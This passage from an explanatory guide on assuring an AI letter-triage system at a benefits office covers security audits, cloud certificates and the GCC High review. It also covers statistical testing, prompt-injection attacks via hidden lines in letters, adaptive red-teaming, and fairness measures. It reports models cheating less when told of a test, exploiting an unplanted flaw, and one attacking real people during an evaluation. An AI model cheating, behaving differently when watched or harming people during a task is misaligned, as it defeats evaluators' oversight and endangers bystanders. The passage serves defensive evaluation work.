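That is a detection rate of 85%, but with only 20 attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Even that range is too optimistic, because it treats the staged intrusions as a random sample of real ones. The testers chose them, and real attackers will choose differently.

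The three misses are more useful than the percentage. If the tester used a valid account and copied files slowly over several days in all three, the office has found one specific gap, which it can close and test again. It should also repeat the other 17 tests, since new alert rules can break old ones.

An alert is no use if nobody reads it. The testers should record how long a person took to act on each alert. They should also count the false alerts that arrived in the same week, because staff who get 500 alerts a day will stop looking at them.

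Penetration testing goes further, because the testers look for their own way in. According to *800-53a*, the plan should at least define the environment, the parts open to attack, the kind of attacker, the attacker's goals, the effort allowed and the rules. Its notes treat a penetration test more as a way to learn about a system's weaknesses and how much work an attacker would need than as a way to verify its safeguards. A result such as "Two testers spent ten days trying to reach the letters from a caseworker's account and failed" is therefore more informative than "The penetration test was passed".

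Nobody reads a summary in any of these tests, so none of them shows whether a summary is correct.

### Findings and continuous monitoring

The assessor finds each determination statement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" means that there may be a problem with how the control works, and the organisation has to decide how much it matters. If the office fixes something before the final report, the assessor has to assess it again. The remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists them with deadlines for dealing with them.

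According to the notes, one failed control, or even several, may not affect the protection the organisation needs. An open path to the weight store would matter less if the store also required a physical key. But weaknesses that look minor when reported separately can be serious in combination. At the benefits office, an intruder on a caseworker's computer could use the open path to reach the model file and then copy it slowly enough to raise no alert.

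The evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the assessor leaves. For checks that a program can run, NIST (2016) describes automated assessment as comparing the system's desired state with its actual state. The office could rerun its 23 probes every night and alert someone if the table changes. It can't automate the interviews, so it needs to schedule them. After the system changes, the assessor can concentrate on the controls that the change may have affected.

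### What certificates cover

The benefits office can do all this for its own part of the platform, but it can't run its own tests inside the cloud provider's data centre. For the provider's part, it relies on certificates and audit reports, which vary widely in what they cover.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews cloud services so that each US agency doesn't have to start from scratch. It used to "authorise" services and now "certifies" them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the change is meant to avoid confusion with an authorisation to operate, which only an agency can give.

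FedRAMP's page of marketplace designations lists two labels. "FedRAMP Certified (Rev5)" means that a service has completed an assessment at one point in time, "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". "FedRAMP Validated (20x)" means that the provider has shown it can keep its evidence current as the service changes. However, FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), from the May preview of the new rules, gives "FedRAMP Certification" as the only official label. Buyers may see either wording and should ask whether the service was assessed under Rev5 or 20x.

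The distinction will matter for some time. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

Each certification also has a class, from A to D. Class A is for newcomers and can rely on existing reports, while B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP says the classes indicate the depth of information in the package, "not the 'security level'" of the product. Davis Wright Tremaine, a specialist law firm, describes them instead as levels of security that the service will provide, and busy buyers are likely to make the same mistake.

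In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls against published criteria. The report always covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. The provider writes the description of the system under audit, so the office should check that it includes the AI service and not just the storage. The office should also look for the list of controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate.

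"Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time for the provider's stated purposes. The term can be mistaken for a promise about the model, but an auditor could confirm that every letter went in and every summary came out without comparing any summary with its letter.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system, the way an organisation identifies its security risks, chooses controls and keeps them under review. It applies only within its stated scope, so a company could hold a genuine certificate that covers its head office and main data centre but not its model-serving business. The buyer should read the scope first, then ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company chose and its reasons for leaving others out.

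None of these documents gives a recall figure for urgent letters. Some organisations have nevertheless accepted a certificate in place of a model test.

### When the platform check itself fails

Platform assurance can also fail at assessing the platform itself. The best-documented recent case is FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the review using internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, as well as interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

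The US Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor evaluated it. The package reached FedRAMP that April. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams showing where it encrypted data in transit. When Microsoft said this was too difficult for every service, they suggested starting with one, the email service Exchange Online. They never got the detail they wanted. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, and FedRAMP ended the process.

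A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with vulnerability scanning and with how quickly Microsoft fixed flaws. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, because agencies had been allowed to use the service during the review and so many were using it by then that refusing seemed worse than approving it. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report about the deficiencies and unknown risks.

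The outside assessors were supposed to catch such problems earlier, but the company under assessment hires and pays them. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two of the firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they couldn't get enough information from Microsoft. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos denied it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and said that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams.

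Microsoft disputes much of this. Its liaison with FedRAMP, John Bergin, told ProPublica that there was no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. In Microsoft's public reply, *Built on Trust*, company vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and said that GCC High had gone through a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". Lorimer added that authorisations normally come with a plan for dealing with remaining problems, and that monitoring continues afterwards.

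Lorimer is right that such plans are normal, and Bergin's complaint about the missing standard may well be fair. But the reply doesn't address the reviewers' finding that they could not assess the system's overall security. A plan of action can only cover weaknesses that somebody has found, so it can't list any in the services the second team never reached.

On this record, FedRAMP's approval of GCC High was weak evidence that the service was secure, because FedRAMP's own reviewers had said they couldn't tell whether it was. That doesn't prove GCC High is insecure. ProPublica did not report a break-in there, and the Chinese hackers who stole officials' emails in 2023 got into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had also authorised.

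The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves. White House guidance from 2024 had called for an expert programme that could validate providers' claims. The narrower role leaves agencies to judge security themselves, and ProPublica found that they often lack the staff to do so.

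A buyer with little time can still check the package behind the approval for any cover report, the list of services that reviewers examined, and the unresolved findings. An agency considering GCC High would have learned from the cover report alone that the approval came with unknown risks.

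## Testing the model for safety and resistance to attack

A cloud provider can give the benefits office an audit report, but the office has to produce evidence of how its fine-tuned model treats claimants' letters itself, by running the model and reading its output.

Testing the model takes six steps. The office defines the behaviour it forbids and the attacker it expects, builds the test items, sets the scoring and the pass mark, runs the test (often the quickest step), estimates the uncertainty, and reports what it didn't test.

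### The forbidden behaviour and the attacker

The office starts with two rules. The first is that a summary must never report a concession the writer didn't make, such as withdrawing a claim or agreeing to repay money. A caseworker who trusts an invented concession might stop someone's payments. This error could occur with any of the 100,000 monthly letters, even without an attacker. The second rule is that hidden text must not change a letter's flag or summary.

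To test the rule on hidden text, the office has to describe the person hiding it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's draft taxonomy (Hamin, 2026), sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The office's most likely attacker is an applicant who wants a faster answer, can send letters but can't access the server, and knows from the news that a language model reads the post.

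Because the model is open-weight, the applicant may also be able to download the original version and try thousands of hidden lines at home. The office's fine-tuned copy will respond somewhat differently, but the applicant can mail in whichever lines worked best, so the office can't assume that an attacker gets only one attempt per mailing. A former employee who knows the model's exact instructions would be an even stronger attacker, and good results against the applicant would be little evidence that the model could resist that person.

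### NIST's four stages

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 offers a four-stage method for designing tests like these. Marks (2026) names the stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The table applies them to invented concessions.

| Stage | At the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide that the office needs to know how often summaries invent concessions, and who will act on the answer |
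| Define and construct | Choose the measure, collect the letters and write the scoring rules |
| Apply and measure | Run the model and score its summaries |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Work out which conclusions the results support and which they leave open |

NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. At the office, an Event might be a run of 300 letters, a Tool the program that compares each summary with its letter, and a Block the accuracy of the summaries. NIST intends the method to work for anything from a statistical formula to an AI agent.

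According to Marks, the draft also warns about Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. If the office's supplier keeps adjusting the model until it passes on the same 300 letters, the score will rise, but the summaries of next month's post may be no better. The office should therefore keep its test letters away from whoever tunes the model. Marks says NIST also recommends combining several kinds of evaluation and testing in real conditions, rather than relying on benchmarks (standard public tests) alone.

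The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks considers this flexibility part of its value, and warns compliance departments against turning the four stages into another checklist. But the flexibility also means that an organisation could choose an easy objective, follow all four stages properly and learn very little, so anyone reviewing a TEVV-Athlon should read the objectives before the results. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October, so the details may change.

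### Building and scoring the test

To test for invented concessions, the office needs letters like those it actually receives. It picks them at random from recent months, excluding the 20,000 it used for fine-tuning because the model may do better on letters it has already seen. Random selection includes awkward cases (bad handwriting, coffee stains, eleven-page complaints) that staff tend to leave out when they write examples themselves.

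To test the model on hidden text, the office pairs each routine letter with a copy that contains a hidden line, and a tester runs both. Without the clean copy, the tester couldn't tell whether the hidden line caused a flag or the model would have flagged the letter anyway.

Testing must also measure the harm a defence does. A filter that holds back every letter with small print would stop the hidden lines, but also many harmless letters on headed paper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows this trade-off in hacking-related requests to Anthropic's coding tool. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more requests that it should have accepted.

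The office then writes down what counts as a failure. "The claimant may wish to withdraw" is a borderline case, and staff should use practice letters to decide how to score such cases before they see any results. Two people score each summary separately, and a third decides when they disagree. A second language model could do the scoring faster, but staff would have to check its scores against their own. If it catches only half of the invented concessions, the true rate is about twice the measured rate.

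Finally, the office records the exact model, its instructions, its settings and whether any filters were on. Anthropic states in the Sonnet 5 card that its results come from the final version of the model with safeguards included, unless it specifies otherwise. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether a low failure rate comes from the model or from a filter in front of it.

### What a clean run shows

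Suppose the office tests the model on 300 letters and finds no invented concessions in the summaries. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that any one summary is acceptable is 1 − p. For n independent letters, the probability that all the summaries are acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a true rate of 2%, a clean run of 300 would happen only 0.2% of the time, so the office can reasonably rule that rate out. With a true rate of 1%, it would happen about 5% of the time. By convention, testers stop at that point and call the rate the 95% upper bound. The general formula comes from setting the probability of a clean run to 5%:

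(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Letters tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 18,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
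| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the model could still be inventing 1,000 concessions a month. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. If the office can tolerate at most 100 a month, it needs to test about 3,000 letters and find no failures.

The office can use the same mathematics to choose its pass mark. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, it can test 299 letters and allow no failures, 473 and allow one, or 628 and allow two. The larger tests take more work, but they are less likely to fail a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-letter test.

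The office has to choose one of these plans and keep to it. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-letter test. If the supplier may retry with new letters after each failure, the model's chance of passing within ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The report should therefore include every run, especially any that came before the pass.

### When 300 letters count for fewer

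The formula assumes independent trials, but test items often aren't independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 letters and makes ten versions of each by changing names, dates and a few words. If the model treats all ten versions of a letter alike, the office has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Most cases fall in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of trials run, m is the number of versions of each letter, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials count as about 55 independent trials, which gives a bound of roughly 5%. Running the same letter several times has a similar effect, since it shows how much the model's answers vary but adds no new letters.

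Unrepresentative test letters can do more damage, and no formula corrects for them. Suppose one letter in ten is handwritten and the test contains only typed ones. A clean run is then evidence about only 90% of the post, even if the test includes thirty thousand letters. In the worst case, 1% of typed letters and all handwritten ones would fail, giving an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. The real figure is surely lower, but the office would be relying on its general impression of the model for the handwritten letters.

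Attacks are harder still to sample, because nobody has a list of future attacks to draw from at random. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the developer's browser scenarios. By the formula, the upper bound on the attack success rate is still 2.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, not to new kinds of attack.

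### Repeated attempts

An applicant whose hidden line fails can try another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, the applicant has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. One success may be enough, since the applicant can reuse the line or post it on a forum.

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes such rates for Opus 5 and its rivals from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on another Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6. The last column of the table shows the rates predicted by the formula from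 the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

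Every measured rate is below the prediction, probably because some targets are much easier than others. If two of 100 kinds of letter are vulnerable to a hidden line half the time and the other 98 never are, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each kind, the attacker has succeeded with only about 2% of them, compared with 63% if every kind had the same 1% weakness. A single-attempt rate of 1% is consistent with either situation, so the office has to measure repeated attempts directly.

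The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time in a graphical interface but failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the graphical interface rate to 57.1%. None of these tests used scanned letters, so the office can use published rates to choose which models to try, but it can't report them as its own results.

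### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks is useful for comparing this year's model with last year's, but it is weak evidence of how well a model will resist an attacker who studies the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from its successes and failures) and human testers. Against most of the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

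Those defences date from 2025, and the models in the table above have improved since, so the 90% figure isn't a forecast for the benefits office. But the defences were the same in both sets of results. Most of the difference came from how hard the attackers tried, and a developer testing its own defence has little incentive to try hard.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, likewise argued that 6,000 failed attempts in one case give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate in that case at 0.05%. Willison advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Applying that advice requires knowing what the model has permission to do, which an attack success rate does not measure.

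The office should therefore run two tests. In the first, it repeats the same few hundred attacks on every new version of the model. In the second, it gives its red team the model, the model's instructions and a description of every filter, and lets the team revise its attacks after each failure. As in a penetration test, the red team should report the effort behind the result of this second test, for example "two people found a working line after nine hours", so that the office can judge whether an applicant would spend that long on it.

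If a red team finds nothing, the model may be strong or the team may be weak. One way to tell which is to have the team attack an older model with a known weakness. If the team misses that weakness too, its clean result on the new model is little evidence that the new model can resist attack.

### Mathematical guarantees

Certified robustness aims to avoid sampling altogether. A certificate proves that no change to a given input, within a stated limit, can alter the model's output.

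The office could build a simple version itself. For each letter, it would make copies that each leave out a different line, run the model on all of them, and flag the letter only if the model flags every copy. Suppose an applicant adds one hidden line to a routine letter that the model would not flag. The copy without that line is identical to the original letter, so the model doesn't flag it, and the letter stays unflagged whatever the hidden line says. The proof assumes only that the model always gives the same answer to the same text and that the scanner reads the hidden text as a single line.

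This is a real guarantee, but it would make the office's service worse. A letter of 30 lines needs 30 runs, or about 3 million runs a month if letters average that length. More seriously, the tenant who has to return the keys on Friday may mention the deadline in only one line. The copy without that line contains nothing urgent, so a letter that the model would have flagged correctly goes to the bottom of the pile. An applicant can also get round the certificate by hiding two lines.

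Researchers have done more with images. In randomised smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. If at least a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) get that answer, no change smaller than R can alter it, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16.

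A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly across them is about three-quarters of one brightness step out of 255 at each value. A visible sticker on a road sign would usually be a far bigger change, so the certificate would not cover it.

Cullen and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that such methods aren't ready for practical use. They say, among other reasons, that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging a certification scheme, and that the word "guaranteed" can itself create a security risk by leading users to expect too much. The office's one-line certificate supports the second point, because a manager told that the model was "certified against hidden text" would probably not ask how many lines the certificate covers.

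In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof about what defences cannot do, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for moving to a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

In the modern form of Gödel's first theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as a new axiom creates a larger set that leaves another such statement. Patching a safeguard is similar, which fits NIST's advice to keep updating.

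An argument of this kind depends on its assumptions. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply, and mathematicians have a complete set of axioms for it. An organisation should check that a general impossibility result covers its own system before it gives up on a guarantee. The one-line certificate shows that a guarantee is possible for one narrow kind of attack. Proving that a gap exists also doesn't show how common it is or how long an attacker would need to find it. Even if no safeguard can be complete, the failure rate at the office might be one letter in ten or one in a billion, and only testing can help tell which.

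Schneier, who writes about security, also thinks that prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that a differently built model might be able to separate trusted from untrusted text. Such a model seems possible, but the office has to test the one it has.

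### Models that suspect a test

These tests assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. For recent models, testers have to check that assumption. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real work, and that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

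Neo Research found that two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect when someone is evaluating them, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in a small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

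The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and its author calls the results very tentative. The same post also reports, perhaps more worryingly, that Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the traps in the author's benchmark but exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap. If this pattern is general, tests full of obvious temptations will make a model look more honest than it is.

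In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the evaluations. The gaps were largest for the models whose outputs most often misidentified the evaluation's purpose.

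Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation had no significant effect on the success rate. Telling them its true objective or a false one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. So a model may fail a test because it has inferred the wrong objective, and the same model may do better in ordinary work.

Anthropic said that Sonnet 5's awareness of evaluations had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stronger sign for Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the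 model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can adjust the test results to account for the effect.

Suppose the office gets 3,000 clean results, but the model suspects a test in 90% of the trials. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and rarely suspects one in daily use, only the other 300 results bear directly on daily use. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 1%, or 1,000 letters a month.

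That is a worst case, because it treats the other 2,700 results as worthless, which they probably aren't. The 90% is also assumed rather than measured. But running more trials of the same kind would be an inefficient way to fix the problem, because only one in ten would count.

The benefits office can deal with this problem more easily than developers of AI agents can, because its model only ever sees a letter and a fixed set of instructions. The office can mix test letters into the live post, using the same scanner, format and instructions, so that they differ little from real ones. It can then have staff check a random sample of summaries of real letters. If the failure rates differ, the office should rely on the rate for real letters and find out what was unusual about the test letters.

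It can also copy peralice's method and run the same letters with and without a line announcing a test. A clear difference in the model's responses would be a warning, but finding none would offer only limited reassurance, since the model may have suspected a test both times.

Models can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

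Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. A failure in a test shows that the model can behave that way, even if the test overstates how often it would. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

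### Reporting what went untested

Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their test results. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Opus 4.8 in four settings and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks in one setting. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Because Anthropic disclosed the most, it also gave its critics the most to quote. A buyer can't rank the three developers from these documents.

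Marks suggests four questions to ask before relying on an evaluation: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose its measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. The last question is the easiest to leave out, because no program produces the answer automatically.

The office might report, "We found no invented concessions in 3,000 letters drawn at random from the March to May post. If later post is similar, the rate is probably below 0.1%, or 100 letters a month. We did not test letters in Welsh, letters of more than ten pages, or letters about the new housing benefit, which started in June." An official who reads this can have staff read the housing letters themselves until someone has tested the model on them.

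## Testing the model for fairness

If one in eleven urgent letters is not in English, a model with 90% overall recall could catch 92% of the English letters and only 70% of the others.

Access, network and logging controls don't measure that gap. An access control determines who can open a letter, a network control determines which machines can exchange it, and a log records which flag the model gave it. To find the gap, testers need to know which letters were urgent and which group each writer belongs to, and then compare the groups. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, writes that FedRAMP authorisation would catch security vulnerabilities but would not be useful for detecting bias. Hickok is right about bias, but overstates how well authorisation catches vulnerabilities, given the GCC High review.

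The platform helps in one way, by keeping the records that a fairness test needs. For each letter, the office should store the language, the model version, whether the model flagged it and the caseworker's later decision. It has to keep the unflagged letters too, because they include the ones the model should have flagged. If the logs expire after 30 days, the office can't calculate last quarter's recall for each language.

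### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Letters flagged ÷ letters received, for each group |
| Four-fifths ratio | Lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate |
| Recall by group | Urgent letters flagged ÷ urgent letters received, for each group |
| Calibration within groups | Of the letters with score s, the share that are urgent is s, in every group |

Calibration applies to models that give each letter a score before deciding whether to flag it. If the scores are calibrated within groups, 30% of the letters that score 0.3 are urgent, among both the English letters and the Spanish ones.

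The four-fifths ratio comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. Under them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below 80% of the highest group's rate. A smaller difference could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers.

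The guidelines have since lost their official standing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called them an unconstitutional reading of the law, and in December the EEOC approved a rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review notes that such rescissions do not change the statute, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims over unequal outcomes. Researchers also use the ratio far outside hiring, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), so it may well appear in a supplier's report.

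### English and Spanish letters

Suppose the office tests its model on 1,000 English letters and 1,000 Spanish ones, with 200 urgent letters in each set.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Letters flagged | 220 | 190 |
| Urgent letters flagged | 180 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 22% | 19% |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| Routine letters flagged by mistake | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Flagged letters that are urgent | 82% | 79% |
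| Unflagged letters that are urgent | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The four-fifths ratio is 19/22, or 0.86, which passes. But the model misses 50 urgent Spanish letters and only 20 urgent English ones.

The gap in recall is 15 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is

15 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) × 100 = 15 ± 7.3

or roughly 8 to 22 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though its size is uncertain. With only 20 urgent letters in each language, the margin would be about 23 points either way, and the office couldn't have told the same gap from no gap at all.

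The ratio doesn't reveal the problem because it includes both correct and mistaken flags. If the model flagged 30 more routine Spanish letters by mistake, both selection rates would be 22% and the ratio would be 1.0, but recall for Spanish letters would still be 75%. The ratio would also be higher than in the test on the office's real post, where only 2% of letters are urgent. With recall unchanged and 5% of routine letters still flagged by mistake, the model would flag 67 of every 1,000 English letters and 64 of every 1,000 Spanish ones, a ratio of 0.96.

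### When the measures conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three reasonable demands are usually incompatible: calibration within groups, equal average scores for urgent letters across the two groups, and equal average scores for routine letters across the two groups. The last two are the equivalent, for scores, of equal error rates. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the same share of letters is urgent in each group (equal base rates).

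Simple arithmetic shows why. If b is the base rate and f is the share of routine letters flagged by mistake, then

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose the model has 90% recall and a 5% false flag rate in both languages, but 20% of English letters are urgent and only 10% of Spanish ones. Precision is then 82% for English and 67% for Spanish, so a flagged Spanish letter is less likely to be urgent. To raise Spanish precision to 82% without changing recall, the office would have to cut the Spanish false flag rate to 2.2%, and the two languages would no longer have equal false flag rates.

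Both sets in the office's test have a base rate of 20%, so no theorem makes the model's 15-point gap unavoidable. A supplier who says that "fairness measures always conflict" should have to show that the base rates differ.

Where they do differ, the size of the conflict depends on the model. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that for a score that is calibrated across everyone taken together, the weighted violations of the three demands add up to

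mean squared error × (Spanish share of urgent letters − Spanish share of routine letters)

With 1,000 letters in each language and base rates of 20% and 10%, Spanish letters make up 33% of the urgent ones and 53% of the routine ones. The second factor is about −0.2, and halving the model's squared error halves the total. Violations in opposite directions cancel, so a total of zero doesn't rule out a gap in recall. But a more accurate model does leave less net unfairness to distribute. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness adjustments mostly swapped one violation for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

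Imposing the two demands at different stages can partly resolve the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin cite earlier work in which the score is calibrated and the decisions based on it have equal error rates. The office could do this by using a lower threshold for flagging Spanish letters, but it would need legal advice first because it would be deliberately treating the two groups differently.

### Choosing the measure from the harm

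The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica found in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Each side was right about its own measure, but the two criteria cannot both hold when reoffending rates differ between the groups, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts.

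The office can avoid that argument by asking who gets hurt, and by which mistake.

| Harm | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| An urgent letter waits at the bottom of the pile | Recall |
| The office investigates an honest claimant for fraud | Share of honest claimants flagged |
| One group gets fewer interviews or grants | Selection rate |
| Staff treat a score as a probability, and it means less for one group | Calibration |
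| A summary plays down someone's illness | Summaries of matched letters |

Recall is the main measure for urgent letters. The office should still report the other measures, because a supplier could raise recall for Spanish letters to 90% by flagging nearly all of them, and caseworkers would soon stop trusting the flags.

### Changing only the name or the dialect

Recall by group shows that a gap exists but not why. People writing in Spanish might describe different problems, or the model might be less accurate on Spanish text. Matched-text testing separates these explanations by changing one detail of a text and keeping the rest the same.

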